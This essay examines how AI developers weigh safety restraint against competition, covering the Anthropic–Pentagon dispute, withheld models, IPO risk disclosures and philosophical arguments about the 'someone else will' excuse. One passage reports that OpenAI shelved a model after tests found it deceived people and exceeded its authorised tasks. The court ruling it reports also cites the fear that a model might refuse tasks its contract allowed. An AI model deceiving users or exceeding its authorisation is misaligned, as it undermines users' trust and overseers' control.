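When the talks collapsed in late February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). In March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the Pentagon normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can now remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. A company that builds radars for the air force can still use Claude for its civilian products, but it has to keep that work separate from its defence work and may find it simpler to drop Claude altogether.

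Rivals were ready to take the business. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Sam Altman said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, roughly what Anthropic had asked for. But OpenAI had accepted the wording Anthropic had refused, and it added firmer language on surveillance only after public criticism.

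So the refusal did little to limit what the Pentagon could buy. It may have affected the terms, since OpenAI might have asked for less if Anthropic hadn't made the two limits a public issue. The military also still used Claude in the Iran war after the talks failed.

The government has given several reasons for its position. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. On this view, an elected government decides what its army does within the law, and a software supplier has no mandate to overrule it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, made a more practical argument on television in November. He said that much of the Pentagon's supply chain consists of weapons developers, and that relying on Claude is a weakness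 if those developers can't use it to develop weapons. Michael described Anthropic's terms as forbidding weapons development and battlefield management in general, which is far broader than the two limits Anthropic says the dispute is about.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington accepted, by two votes to one, another reason for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. The judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, not its motives. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version once it was in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply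 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could, in theory, send updates.

The court's reasoning could apply to OpenAI as easily as to Anthropic, because every AI developer trains its models to refuse some things and can send updates. An army needs to know that its software will work when it is needed, but worry about reliability is mainly a reason to buy from someone else, and a weaker reason to tell contractors what they may use.

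In August, a California court had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had violated the company's right to free speech. Both rulings stand because the designations have separate legal bases, and the Pentagon needs only one of them. The Washington ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

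Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

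### What the refusal cost

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, points out that this is Anthropic's own estimate and that no court has assessed it. Anthropic's direct contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, so most of the claimed loss must come from other customers. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could make customers delay or drop purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

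Even a loss of billions is hard to find in the company's results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives figures that imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Revenue grew by 144 per cent in the first full quarter after the designation and by 47 per cent in the next. Mowshowitz, analysing the accounts in his newsletter thezvi, attributes the slowdown to models that users disliked and strong competition from OpenAI, and doesn't list the Pentagon among the causes.

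There were some signs of commercial gain too. The day after Trump's order, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. App downloads bring in little money by themselves, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses. But The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company telling investors that people who use Claude privately often push for it at work. Downloads made out of sympathy could therefore have brought in business customers later, though nobody has published figures that would show this.

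The dispute didn't put investors off for long. SAN reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, above OpenAI's $852 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the shares began trading in November, gave an expected price of $70 to $78, and the final price was $83. Investors were mostly paying for growth, and some might have paid more without the dispute.

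This shows that a company growing this fast could survive the refusal. A start-up that got half its revenue from defence contractors would probably have gone under. Other companies now know that a public refusal may bring a penalty. If that leads them to accept the Pentagon's wording from the start, the penalty will have discouraged restraint at more companies than the one it punished.

### Models held back

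Refusing a customer doesn't slow a company's research. Holding back a finished model is closer to the kind of restraint the race argument describes, because rivals can use the time to sell their own.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it to a limited group of organisations that could use it to repair important systems before attackers had anything similar. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic also gave up the revenue from selling its strongest model to the public. That amount cannot be calculated because the company never offered the model at a market price.

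Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, when the restriction began. Mowshowitz judges that by the third quarter the company was struggling against OpenAI and others. He mentions complaints about models Anthropic did sell, such as Claude Opus 4.7, and calls OpenAI's Astra impressive. Keeping the best model from most customers may have made Anthropic's other models look worse, but he doesn't draw that connection, and its trouble that quarter may simply have come from weak products.

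The restriction also helped Anthropic in Washington. In May, Michael described Mythos as "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, because the model could find and patch vulnerabilities. Pentagon officials were thus still interested in Anthropic's work two months after the Pentagon had declared the company a risk. The same model would have given much less protection to a company that nobody needed.

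OpenAI slowed down after a security incident in July 2026 that involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It had deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

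If slowing down cost OpenAI its place, the loss should have appeared between July and November. But in the third quarter, Anthropic was losing ground to OpenAI. In late October, Mowshowitz thought Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it did in November. So OpenAI was behind for some weeks, at least in one experienced user's opinion. It might have been behind even without slowing down, since nobody outside the company knows how GPT-6.1 would have compared.

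OpenAI also gave up less than it seems. A company that sells an agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions can expect complaints, cancelled contracts and perhaps lawsuits. GPT-6.2 did very well in Gray Swan's tests of cheating. Those tests didn't measure quite the same faults, but the result is consistent with OpenAI having used the extra time to fix something its customers would have minded. Delays of this kind are poor evidence of what a company would do with a model that served its customers very well but endangered other people.

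### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares in the United States must warn buyers about anything that might hurt their investment. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, devotes nearly a third of its 335 pages to such warnings. Lawyers tend to include every conceivable problem, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so a risk's inclusion is weak evidence of how likely management thinks it is. The warnings are more useful for seeing how Anthropic thinks safety, speed and rivals affect its profits.

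Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, and that it might misjudge whether a model is safe enough to release. If it discovers a dangerous ability only after release, it may have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". Carelessness can therefore cost the developer money too, which the simplest version of the race argument leaves out.

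NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, so some risks would remain whatever Anthropic did. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports its warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. After Three Mile Island, the owners of American nuclear plants began policing one another because they believed the same about their own industry. AI companies have the same selfish reason to care about a careless competitor, but so far they have no comparable way to act on it.

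Insurance is one of the missing incentives for safety. The nuclear operators' joint insurer charged safer plants less, whereas Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more damage than any single insurer, and perhaps the entire insurance industry, could cover. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so if a disaster did ten times that much damage, other people would bear nine tenths of the harm. The company's fear of bankruptcy is a correspondingly weak reason to be careful.

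Mowshowitz took a bleak view of the whole filing. He concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow frontier development only if the industry did so together. He also noted that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that investors are funding a race to more autonomous AI while the company admits that capability could outpace safety.

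Events soon complicated that reading. On 2 November Anthropic told investors that AI might "imminently" be accelerating progress dramatically, by the company's own definition, and eight days later it said that this had happened. At the end of the month it unilaterally delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Either the company had understated in the filing what it was willing to do, or it changed its mind within five weeks.

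New shareholders could do little to stop such a delay. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. These arrangements reduce the risk that the board would replace a cautious chief executive. They also make restraint at Anthropic depend heavily on seven founders, who may be wrong or come to care more about winning.

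Shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price makes it harder to recruit and raise money. The company needs a great deal of money because it has signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It must pay much of this whether or not it uses the computers. Its revenue depends mostly on how much customers use Claude, so a lasting fall in sales would cut its income without reducing those fixed payments.

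### The race to the top

Amodei thinks markets can also reward restraint. In his November essay, he sets out a "Race to the Top" with three parts. A company can publish its safety methods for others to use. It can attract talented people by behaving responsibly, which pushes competitors to match it. And it can share its analysis of the risks so that the public can better oversee the industry. He stresses that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

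Amodei's main example is recruitment. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some good practice, which he calls X. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have said this, other companies nearly always become much more interested in X. He says customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, which people also underestimate because nobody has to organise it.

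The mechanism is plausible. A few hundred researchers can make a large difference to a developer, so losing several over a missing policy harms the company. But the evidence for the strength of this effect is Amodei's recollection, and he has good reasons to remember the successes.

The spread of safety frameworks is the best public test of whether one company's restraint leads others to follow. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic counts this as a success for its policy. The timing is consistent with that claim, but the British government had also asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and a second summit was due the week after Google's announcement. The other companies may have used Anthropic's framework as a model but published their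 own because of government pressure.

Companies can also copy each other's retreats. Anthropic added an exception to its policy in October 2024 that applies when rivals are careless, and OpenAI adopted its own six months later. Nobody has shown that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, but nobody has shown that the frameworks were copied either, so anyone who counts the frameworks as evidence of copying should also count the exceptions.

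How much a restraint costs seems to matter a good deal to whether other companies adopt it. Anthropic says its ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and few would dispute their purpose, yet only some competitors installed similar filters against help with biological weapons. The practice of giving outside evaluators employee-like access spread faster, at least as a promise, when Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic. In the Pentagon dispute, OpenAI wanted the public to know it had similar limits, but it did not join Anthropic in refusing the contract. This looks like a race to the top that has changed what companies announce more than what they are willing to lose.

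Recruitment can also make restraint more uneven. Suppose two companies each employ 100 safety-minded researchers, and 60 leave the less careful company for the other. Amodei's mechanism has worked if the less careful company responds by improving its practices. Otherwise, that company has only 40 such researchers left to object to its next release, while the careful company has 160 who mostly agree with each other.

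A more basic objection is that a company has to be near the front to set the example, and getting there speeds up everyone else. Amodei accepts this, writing that a leader in the race to the top has more influence over other companies' standards but also accelerates the field. The safety-minded people who join the leader improve its models, rivals respond by spending more, and competitors learn from each strong release what is possible.

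Whether the company does more good than harm depends on how much its example reduces the risk of catastrophe and how much the extra competition raises it. Nobody has measured either. Suppose the risk would have been 10 per cent without the company. If its example cuts that by a fifth, the risk falls to 8 per cent. If the extra competition then raises it by a quarter, the risk returns to 10 per cent. With a slightly stronger example or a slightly weaker effect on speed, the company would reduce the risk overall. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, despite many mistakes. But that record can't show how fast other companies would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

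### When competition leaves ethics alone

Amodei's argument depends on somebody rewarding good conduct. Dewatripont and Tirole argue that competition need not erode ethics even without such rewards, because the suppliers they consider already care about the consequences of what they do.

In a simplified, invented example, a factory can make a product carelessly for $10, causing $4 of harm to other people, or carefully for $12, causing $1 of harm. The owner minds harm to others as much as a loss of her own, so she compares a total of $14 for the careless version with $13 for the careful one and chooses the careful one. She would make the same choice whether she was a monopolist charging $30 or had competitors who had driven the price down to $13, because the comparison doesn't depend on the price.

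It may seem that she would cut corners to win customers from her competitors. But she can win the same customers by accepting 2 less profit on each sale, and she minds that less than 3 of extra harm. (An owner who cared only half as much about others would choose the careless version, at 12 against 12.5, and would do so as a monopolist too.)

Competition becomes a problem when she has no profit left to give up. If careless rivals push the price down to 11, she loses 1 on every careful sale. She might still want to continue, because each sale does 1 of harm and replaces a rival's sale that would have done 4. Counting both money and harm, a careful sale is worth 2 to her (−1 − 1 + 4), while a careless one is worth only 1 (1 − 4 + 4). But unless someone covers her losses, she has to become careless or close. Dewatripont and Tirole make this exception for highly ethical suppliers and non-profits,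 which may need protection from competition.

In the factory example, the owner's concern for others stays the same until she runs out of money. Shleifer's shoe manufacturers, by contrast, become less willing to pay for good conduct as their profits fall, well before they risk bankruptcy. Which assumption is more accurate probably varies from one owner to the next.

The argument applies well to some of what AI companies do, but badly to a race. A filter that adds a little to the cost of each answer resembles the careful product, and a profitable developer that cares about the filter's effect can pay for it by accepting a lower margin. But a developer that is three months late can't always make up for the delay by charging less, and if the largest reward goes to whoever gets there first, a lower price can't win it. Competition makes each extra customer less valuable by shrinking profit margins,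 but it doesn't necessarily shrink the reward for being first.

### When holding back alone is cheap

A delay can lose a company the extra sales its next model would have brought, and it can also lose customers to rivals. Anthropic earned about $184 million a day in the third quarter. If its next model would raise sales by 20 per cent, six weeks without it would mean about $1.5 billion in lost sales. If a rival used those weeks to take a tenth of Anthropic's customers for a year, the loss would be nearly $7 billion. A short delay is therefore fairly cheap if customers stay or soon return, but much more expensive if they settle with a rival. The 20 per cent and the tenth are guesses, and delaying the start of training may not delay the release by as long.

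Restraint also hurts a company less when it doesn't restrict research, as with Anthropic's limits on military use and Google's old pledge on weapons. A company that pauses training and falls behind has weaker products in every market.

Restraint is easier when it protects the company's own customers. Customers would be unlikely to thank OpenAI, for example, for selling them an agent that exceeded its instructions. When the harm would fall on other people, customers have less reason to wait for a safer product, and the company has to rely on its staff, its reputation or its own principles to sustain its restraint.

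Cash reserves also make restraint easier to afford. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could have survived losses that would have put a smaller company out of business. But its $895 billion of commitments far exceeds those reserves, and each new commitment makes the next pause harder to afford.

A company that others find hard to replace can refuse more. The military kept using Claude after the talks collapsed, and the government wanted to deal with Anthropic over Mythos despite the designation. This favours leaders, whereas a company in the middle of the field may lose its customers before anyone notices what it refused. The loss also depends on which customer objects. Most customers who dislike a supplier's terms just go to a competitor, but the Pentagon could make other companies leave as well, which is why a refusal that cost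 at most $200 million in direct sales could turn into a claimed loss of billions.

A long halt in training meets hardly any of these conditions. It would give customers time to move to competitors, weaken every product, and use up the company's financial reserves, because it would still have to pay for computers.

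## Does a rival's lack of restraint excuse one's own?

A long halt in training would be expensive, but that alone doesn't entitle a company to endanger other people. Companies that carry on usually add that if they stopped, someone worse would do the same work. Arms dealers and coal exporters say this too. Even if a company is right about its rivals, it may be wrong to conclude that this justifies carrying on.

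### When stopping lowers the harm

Take a company whose work does 10 units of harm. If it stops, its rivals take over a share *r* of that work, and their version is *k* times as harmful. Total harm then changes by

10 × (*r* × *k* − 1)

so stopping helps only when *r* × *k* is below 1. Suppose the rivals are twice as harmful (*k* = 2). If they take over 70 per cent of the work, they do 14 units of harm in place of the company's 10, and stopping has made things worse by 4. If they take over only 30 per cent, they do 6, and stopping has made things better by 4.

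With rivals like these, the answer changes when the share *r* passes 50 per cent, and few companies could tell whether it is 40 or 60. A company that considers 30 and 70 per cent equally likely should expect stopping to make no difference on average, so its other interests will probably decide whether it stops. The share can even be negative, as in Gan's model of the AI race, where if one of the three companies slows to a safer pace, the other two do too.

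### What happens when one country cuts emissions

When one country emits less, others may emit more, and climate economists have studied this replacement for decades. Michael Hoel's *Global environmental problems* (1991) models countries that each cut emissions until a further cut would cost them more than it was worth to them. If one country then cuts more out of conviction, a further cut becomes less valuable to the others, so they cut a little less.

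*Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (Sturm and Weimann, 2004) gives a numerical example with five countries. One country raises its emissions cut from 30 units to 40, and the other four each lower theirs from 47 to 46. Those four together offset 4 of the 10 extra units, so *r* is 0.4 and total emissions still fall by 6 units. A tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it, so *k* is 1.

Hoel also found that a unilateral cut can backfire if negotiations follow. The country that has already cut is in a weaker bargaining position, and the countries may agree on smaller total cuts than they would have otherwise. An AI company that paused before an industry agreement could have the same problem, because it would have less to offer in return for its rivals' restraint.

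Hoel left open whether a good example might inspire others. Sturm and Weimann tested this with economics students in groups of five. In half of the groups, one player chose first and the others saw the choice. These leaders mostly began with cuts close to what would have been best for everyone, but most of the followers took advantage of them. Brandt (2003) is more hopeful in *Unilateral actions*, arguing that a country that has found cutting to be cheap can prove this to others by cutting. But he adds that the first country to cut is likely to be the one that most overestimates how the others will respond. By the same logic, the last companies to stop racing will tend to be those that trust their rivals least.

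When one country cuts its emissions, increases elsewhere can cancel out part of the cut. Economists call that part *carbon leakage*. They measure it in emissions, so it already combines *r* and *k*. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) collected estimates from 25 modelling studies, which ranged from −8 to 90 per cent and averaged 27. Even the highest is below 100 per cent, the point at which a cut would no longer reduce total emissions. A negative figure means that other countries cut too, for example because they adopt cleaner technology that the first country developed.

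Estimates of leakage based on actual trade are lower. The OECD working paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* covers manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 and puts the median at about 3 per cent and the average at 14. Leakage is much higher for small open economies and for industries such as basic metals, where buyers can easily switch to a foreign supplier.

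Replacement also shrinks as more emitters take part, because fewer are left to replace the emissions that others cut. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10 per cent of the world's emissions lowered leakage by nearly 5 percentage points. One study estimated that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28 to 3 per cent if China joined the European Union's efforts.

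AI companies may be easier to replace than countries. If one withdraws a chatbot, its customers can switch to a similar product the same day. Its research may be harder to replace, since followers learn a good deal from the leader. So *r*, the share that rivals would replace, could be close to 1 for a company's sales and much lower for its contribution to the speed of progress, though nobody has measured either.

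### Who makes the estimates

The people who know the most about *r* and *k* often have a stake in the answer. Offshore Norge, Norway's oil industry association, announced in *Emission effect of cutting Norwegian offshore production* (2021) that producing less oil and gas in Norway would probably *raise* global emissions. The consultancy Rystad Energy, which did the analysis, expected other producers to fill most of the gap, and Norwegian gas is cleaner than the alternatives. Science Norway reported that when the analysis came up in a televised debate, viewers did not learn that the association had paid for it.

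Another consultancy, Vista Analyse, reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Increased Norwegian oil production increases global emissions* estimates that each extra barrel of Norwegian oil adds 47 kilograms of greenhouse gases worldwide, or 90 if the world cuts its emissions quickly. Burning a barrel releases a little over 400 kilograms. So even if each extra barrel adds 47 kilograms, changes elsewhere would cancel out nearly nine tenths of the emissions saved by cutting Norwegian oil production. When *r* × *k* is this close to 1, a modest change in the assumptions can change a product's estimated effect from harmful to beneficial.

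A Wood Mackenzie study for the oil company Aker BP estimated that replacing future Norwegian production like for like with imports would add 230 million tonnes of emissions by 2040. "Like for like" means that *r* is 1, so the study assumed the value that the two other consultancies disagreed about. According to The Conversation's *Why the drug dealer’s defence doesn’t work for exporting coal*, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, defended coal exports by arguing that other countries would replace Australian coal with something dirtier, which is an argument about *k*.

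Some judges have asked for proof that a company's product would replace a rival's. A company that wanted to open a coal mine at Whitehaven, in north-west England, said its coal would replace American coal. DLA Piper's *Friends of the Earth Limited v Secretary of State* (2024) reports that the High Court held that a developer must demonstrate such replacement in detail, though it did not reject the argument in principle. The company had not done this, and the Americans might have sold their coal to someone else. According to King & Spalding's *Following Finch planning permission for coal mine quashed*, the judge thought the replacement would have to be close to perfect.

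Australian judges have disagreed on this question in coal mine cases. In 2016, one was not persuaded that the huge Carmichael mine would have a net effect on global emissions. Pursuit's *Climate change in court* reports that in the later Rocky Hill case, another judge rejected the claim that someone else would mine the coal, partly because the company had no market evidence for it.

AI companies rarely have to prove this. Anthropic's policy requires it to compare its safeguards with its rivals' if it relies on this argument, but the company writes the comparison itself. The excuse is tempting even when little is at stake. In the vaccine experiment, most traders gave up their restraint once others could replace them.

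### Glover's weapons scientist

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He begins with a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist wishes his country did no such research but says, correctly, that if he doesn't do it, someone else will. Glover points out that the same excuse would cover a contract killer or a concentration camp guard, since someone could always be found for those jobs too.

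He nevertheless thinks the excuse is hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as he does. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a guide for students, sums up his position: an action isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference, but actions often make a difference even when they seem not to.

If the scientist takes the job, he gives up time he could have spent on something useful, and the person he displaces might not do anything useful instead. Refusing on principle makes the work a little less respectable among his colleagues and lets him campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Such effects can grow into what Glover calls a spiral, in which each person's choice influences the next, as in a run on a currency. He admits these effects don't always outweigh the reasons for taking the job, especially for an obscure scientist with a large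 family to feed.

Glover is stricter with people who say their own contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 hungry bandits who each steal a villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager notices the loss of any one bean, but all the villagers still go without lunch, and each bandit is still responsible for one lunch's worth of harm. Likewise, five AI developers who each add a small risk to everyone's life can't excuse themselves by saying that each addition is small.

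On Glover's view, a developer who races in order to do so more safely may be doing the right thing, provided that all the effects are counted, including encouraging rivals and making the race more respectable. The developer also has to replace another one. A scientist who takes the only vacancy at the weapons laboratory keeps another scientist out, but a new AI company doesn't close an old one. If four developers each do 10 units of harm and a careful fifth does 5, the total rises from 40 to 45. To prevent a rise, the newcomer would have to reduce the others' combined harm by at least 5 units.

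Critics object that Glover's approach would be disastrous if everyone adopted it, because people are good at persuading themselves that their own wrongdoing makes no difference. Glover replies that a moral view can, without contradiction, recommend that people sometimes act on it in secret. A company that publishes the argument in its policy can't act on it in secret, because every rival can read the policy.

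### Acts that are wrong whoever would do them

During a blackout, looters are emptying a shop. If a passer-by doesn't take a television, someone else will within a minute. The owner loses the same either way, but most people would still call taking it theft and blame the passer-by. On this view, some acts are wrong even if refusing to do them changes nothing.

Glover doubts anyone can say which acts belong on the list of prohibitions. A long list looks arbitrary, and a short list of general prohibitions may have terrible results in unforeseen cases. He is also wary of a milder principle he takes from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover thinks people who follow this principle can avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer as a result. He says we may admire their character and still think they made the wrong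 decision.

Developing AI may not belong on the list of prohibited acts. Most traditional prohibitions concern deliberate killing, and AI developers don't intend to kill anyone. A ban on imposing any risk of death would rule out driving. But someone could reasonably hold that no private company may impose a large risk on people who haven't agreed to it. On that view, a developer whose own staff put the chance of human extinction above 10 per cent would be acting wrongly, even if its rivals would have made the chance 20 per cent.

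### George and the chemist who would replace him

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, who has just earned a chemistry doctorate. George is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain is harming his small children. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would advance the research faster. So *r* is 1 and *k* is above 1, and under the rule, George should accept.

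A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much they increase overall well-being, would say George should obviously take the job. Williams thinks many of us would wonder whether that could be right. The calculation leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If George must give up his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans mean that doing so would best increase overall well-being, he loses his integrity.

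Williams makes a related point about a second case, in which a captain will have twenty prisoners shot unless a visitor called Jim shoots one of them. If Jim refused and the captain said he now had no alternative, the captain would be lying. Likewise, if a company speeds up after a careful rival pauses, that is the company's own decision and the rival did not force it.

Williams's argument isn't an objection to every careful developer. George would be working on something he wishes didn't exist, whereas many people at Anthropic believe in building AI and want to do it well. The argument applies better to a researcher who thinks the work shouldn't be happening and stays only because a replacement would be worse. Calculating *r* and *k* wouldn't settle that researcher's doubts.

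Williams warned that such examples limit the choices available and leave out how the person got into the situation. Unlike George, who did not create the laboratory, an AI company helped create the race it now says it can't leave. It also has options besides accepting or refusing, such as slowing down or lobbying for rules. Williams also thought George was too obscure for others to follow his example, but a leading AI company is prominent enough that others could follow its example.

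### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic bases its warning against pausing alone on consequences, writing in its policy that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Under the rule, this warning means that *r* × *k* could be above 1, but the company doesn't estimate either number.

Its prediction that the least careful developers would then set the pace seems doubtful, at least for a short pause. Its closest rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, would presumably do so instead, and they came second and third to Anthropic in the *AI Safety Index*. The companies with the lowest scores were well behind the frontier. The grades suggest that *k* may not be far above 1, although they don't measure harm. If *k* were 1.2, a pause would lower total harm unless rivals took over more than 83 per cent of the work.

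The simple rule leaves out Anthropic's other concern, the loss of safety research. In the example where stopping lowered harm by 4 units, suppose the company's research would have prevented 5 units of harm by others. Stopping would then raise total harm by 1 unit. How much research a pause would halt depends on what the company stops doing. A company that delays its next model can still study the ones it has, although it may have less money for that work if its customers leave.

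In June 2026 Anthropic made a weaker claim. Quartz reports that Anthropic rejected an immediate pause by a single company because it would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation Anthropic thought necessary. This is a reason to expect little benefit from a lone pause, but not to expect harm.

### Who should decide

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, doesn't think Anthropic should answer these questions for everyone. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) responds to the September essay in which Amodei called for slower AI development. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. But Anthropic was winning the race at the time and was about to go public, and Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company. He expects Anthropic to revise them when they get in its way.

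Amodei compared the outside evaluators he wanted inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it. He expects that evaluators who sit next to Anthropic staff, with the same skills and data but far lower pay, will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. The Chinese newspaper Global Times was suspicious for a different reason. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes it as calling the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

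Karpf's suspicion about motives fits a joint slowdown better than a lone one. The leader keeps its lead if everyone slows down equally, but loses some of it by slowing down alone, as Anthropic briefly did when it delayed training its next model in November. His objection to the industry regulating itself applies in both cases. Even if Anthropic had estimated *r* and *k* perfectly, the people who would bear the risk would have had no say in the decision.

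### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, objected to the same reasoning. In a public statement, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish translation, he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in the risks. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the risks well but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this an arrogant gamble that no private company should take, because it requires extraordinary confidence that no better path exists.

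According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Coxon found Anthropic's safety work sincere but thought that no company could develop such AI responsibly without government action or a coordinated slowdown. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes his suggestion that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

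Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10 per cent, and that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and Coxon left, although they held much the same view of the danger.

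Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon also acknowledged his departure would not slow the race by itself. Anthropic could hire someone else to do his job, so *r* was probably close to 1. Glover would also count the side effects. Alberto thinks worries about AI safety became mainstream after the resignation, and a researcher who had quietly stayed could not have had that effect. Coxon's own reason, that he did not want to take part, was closer to Williams's.

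He thus accepted that stopping alone would achieve little, but denied that this justified going on. A company that uses the same premise to justify continuing has to show more than that its rivals are worse. If *r* is 0.7 and *k* is 2, stopping raises harm from 10 units to 14, but carrying on with better safeguards might lower it to 5. A reason not to stop therefore doesn't justify carrying on without those safeguards. Nor does it justify any extra danger the company creates by moving faster than its rivals would have done without it.

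The excuse also depends on what rivals would do, which can change. After Amodei's essay, Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support for his proposal to slow down. If they meant it, a company can no longer assume that they would race ahead while it held back.

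## What makes restraint hold across competitors?

Altman, Musk and Hassabis could support a slowdown in September 2026 without having to slow down. A company that intends to hold back needs stronger evidence than such support that its rivals will too, or some reason to expect that a rival who races will regret it.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield name five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. These conditions correspond to the numbers in the two-developer game, shown here for case B, the stag hunt.

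| Condition | Meaning | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Being careful together pays well | 47.5 each |
| Low advantage | Going fast against a careful rival pays little | 40 |
| Low exposure | Being careful against a fast rival costs little | 10 |
| Shared downside | Racing together pays badly | 20 each |
| High trust | Each expects the other to be careful | At least 57% sure |

If the payoff for being careful against a fast rival rose from 10 to 15, a developer would need only 40 per cent confidence in its rival's restraint to choose restraint itself. In case A, the prisoner's dilemma, no level of confidence is enough. Better information about rivals can therefore make restraint hold in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs have to change.

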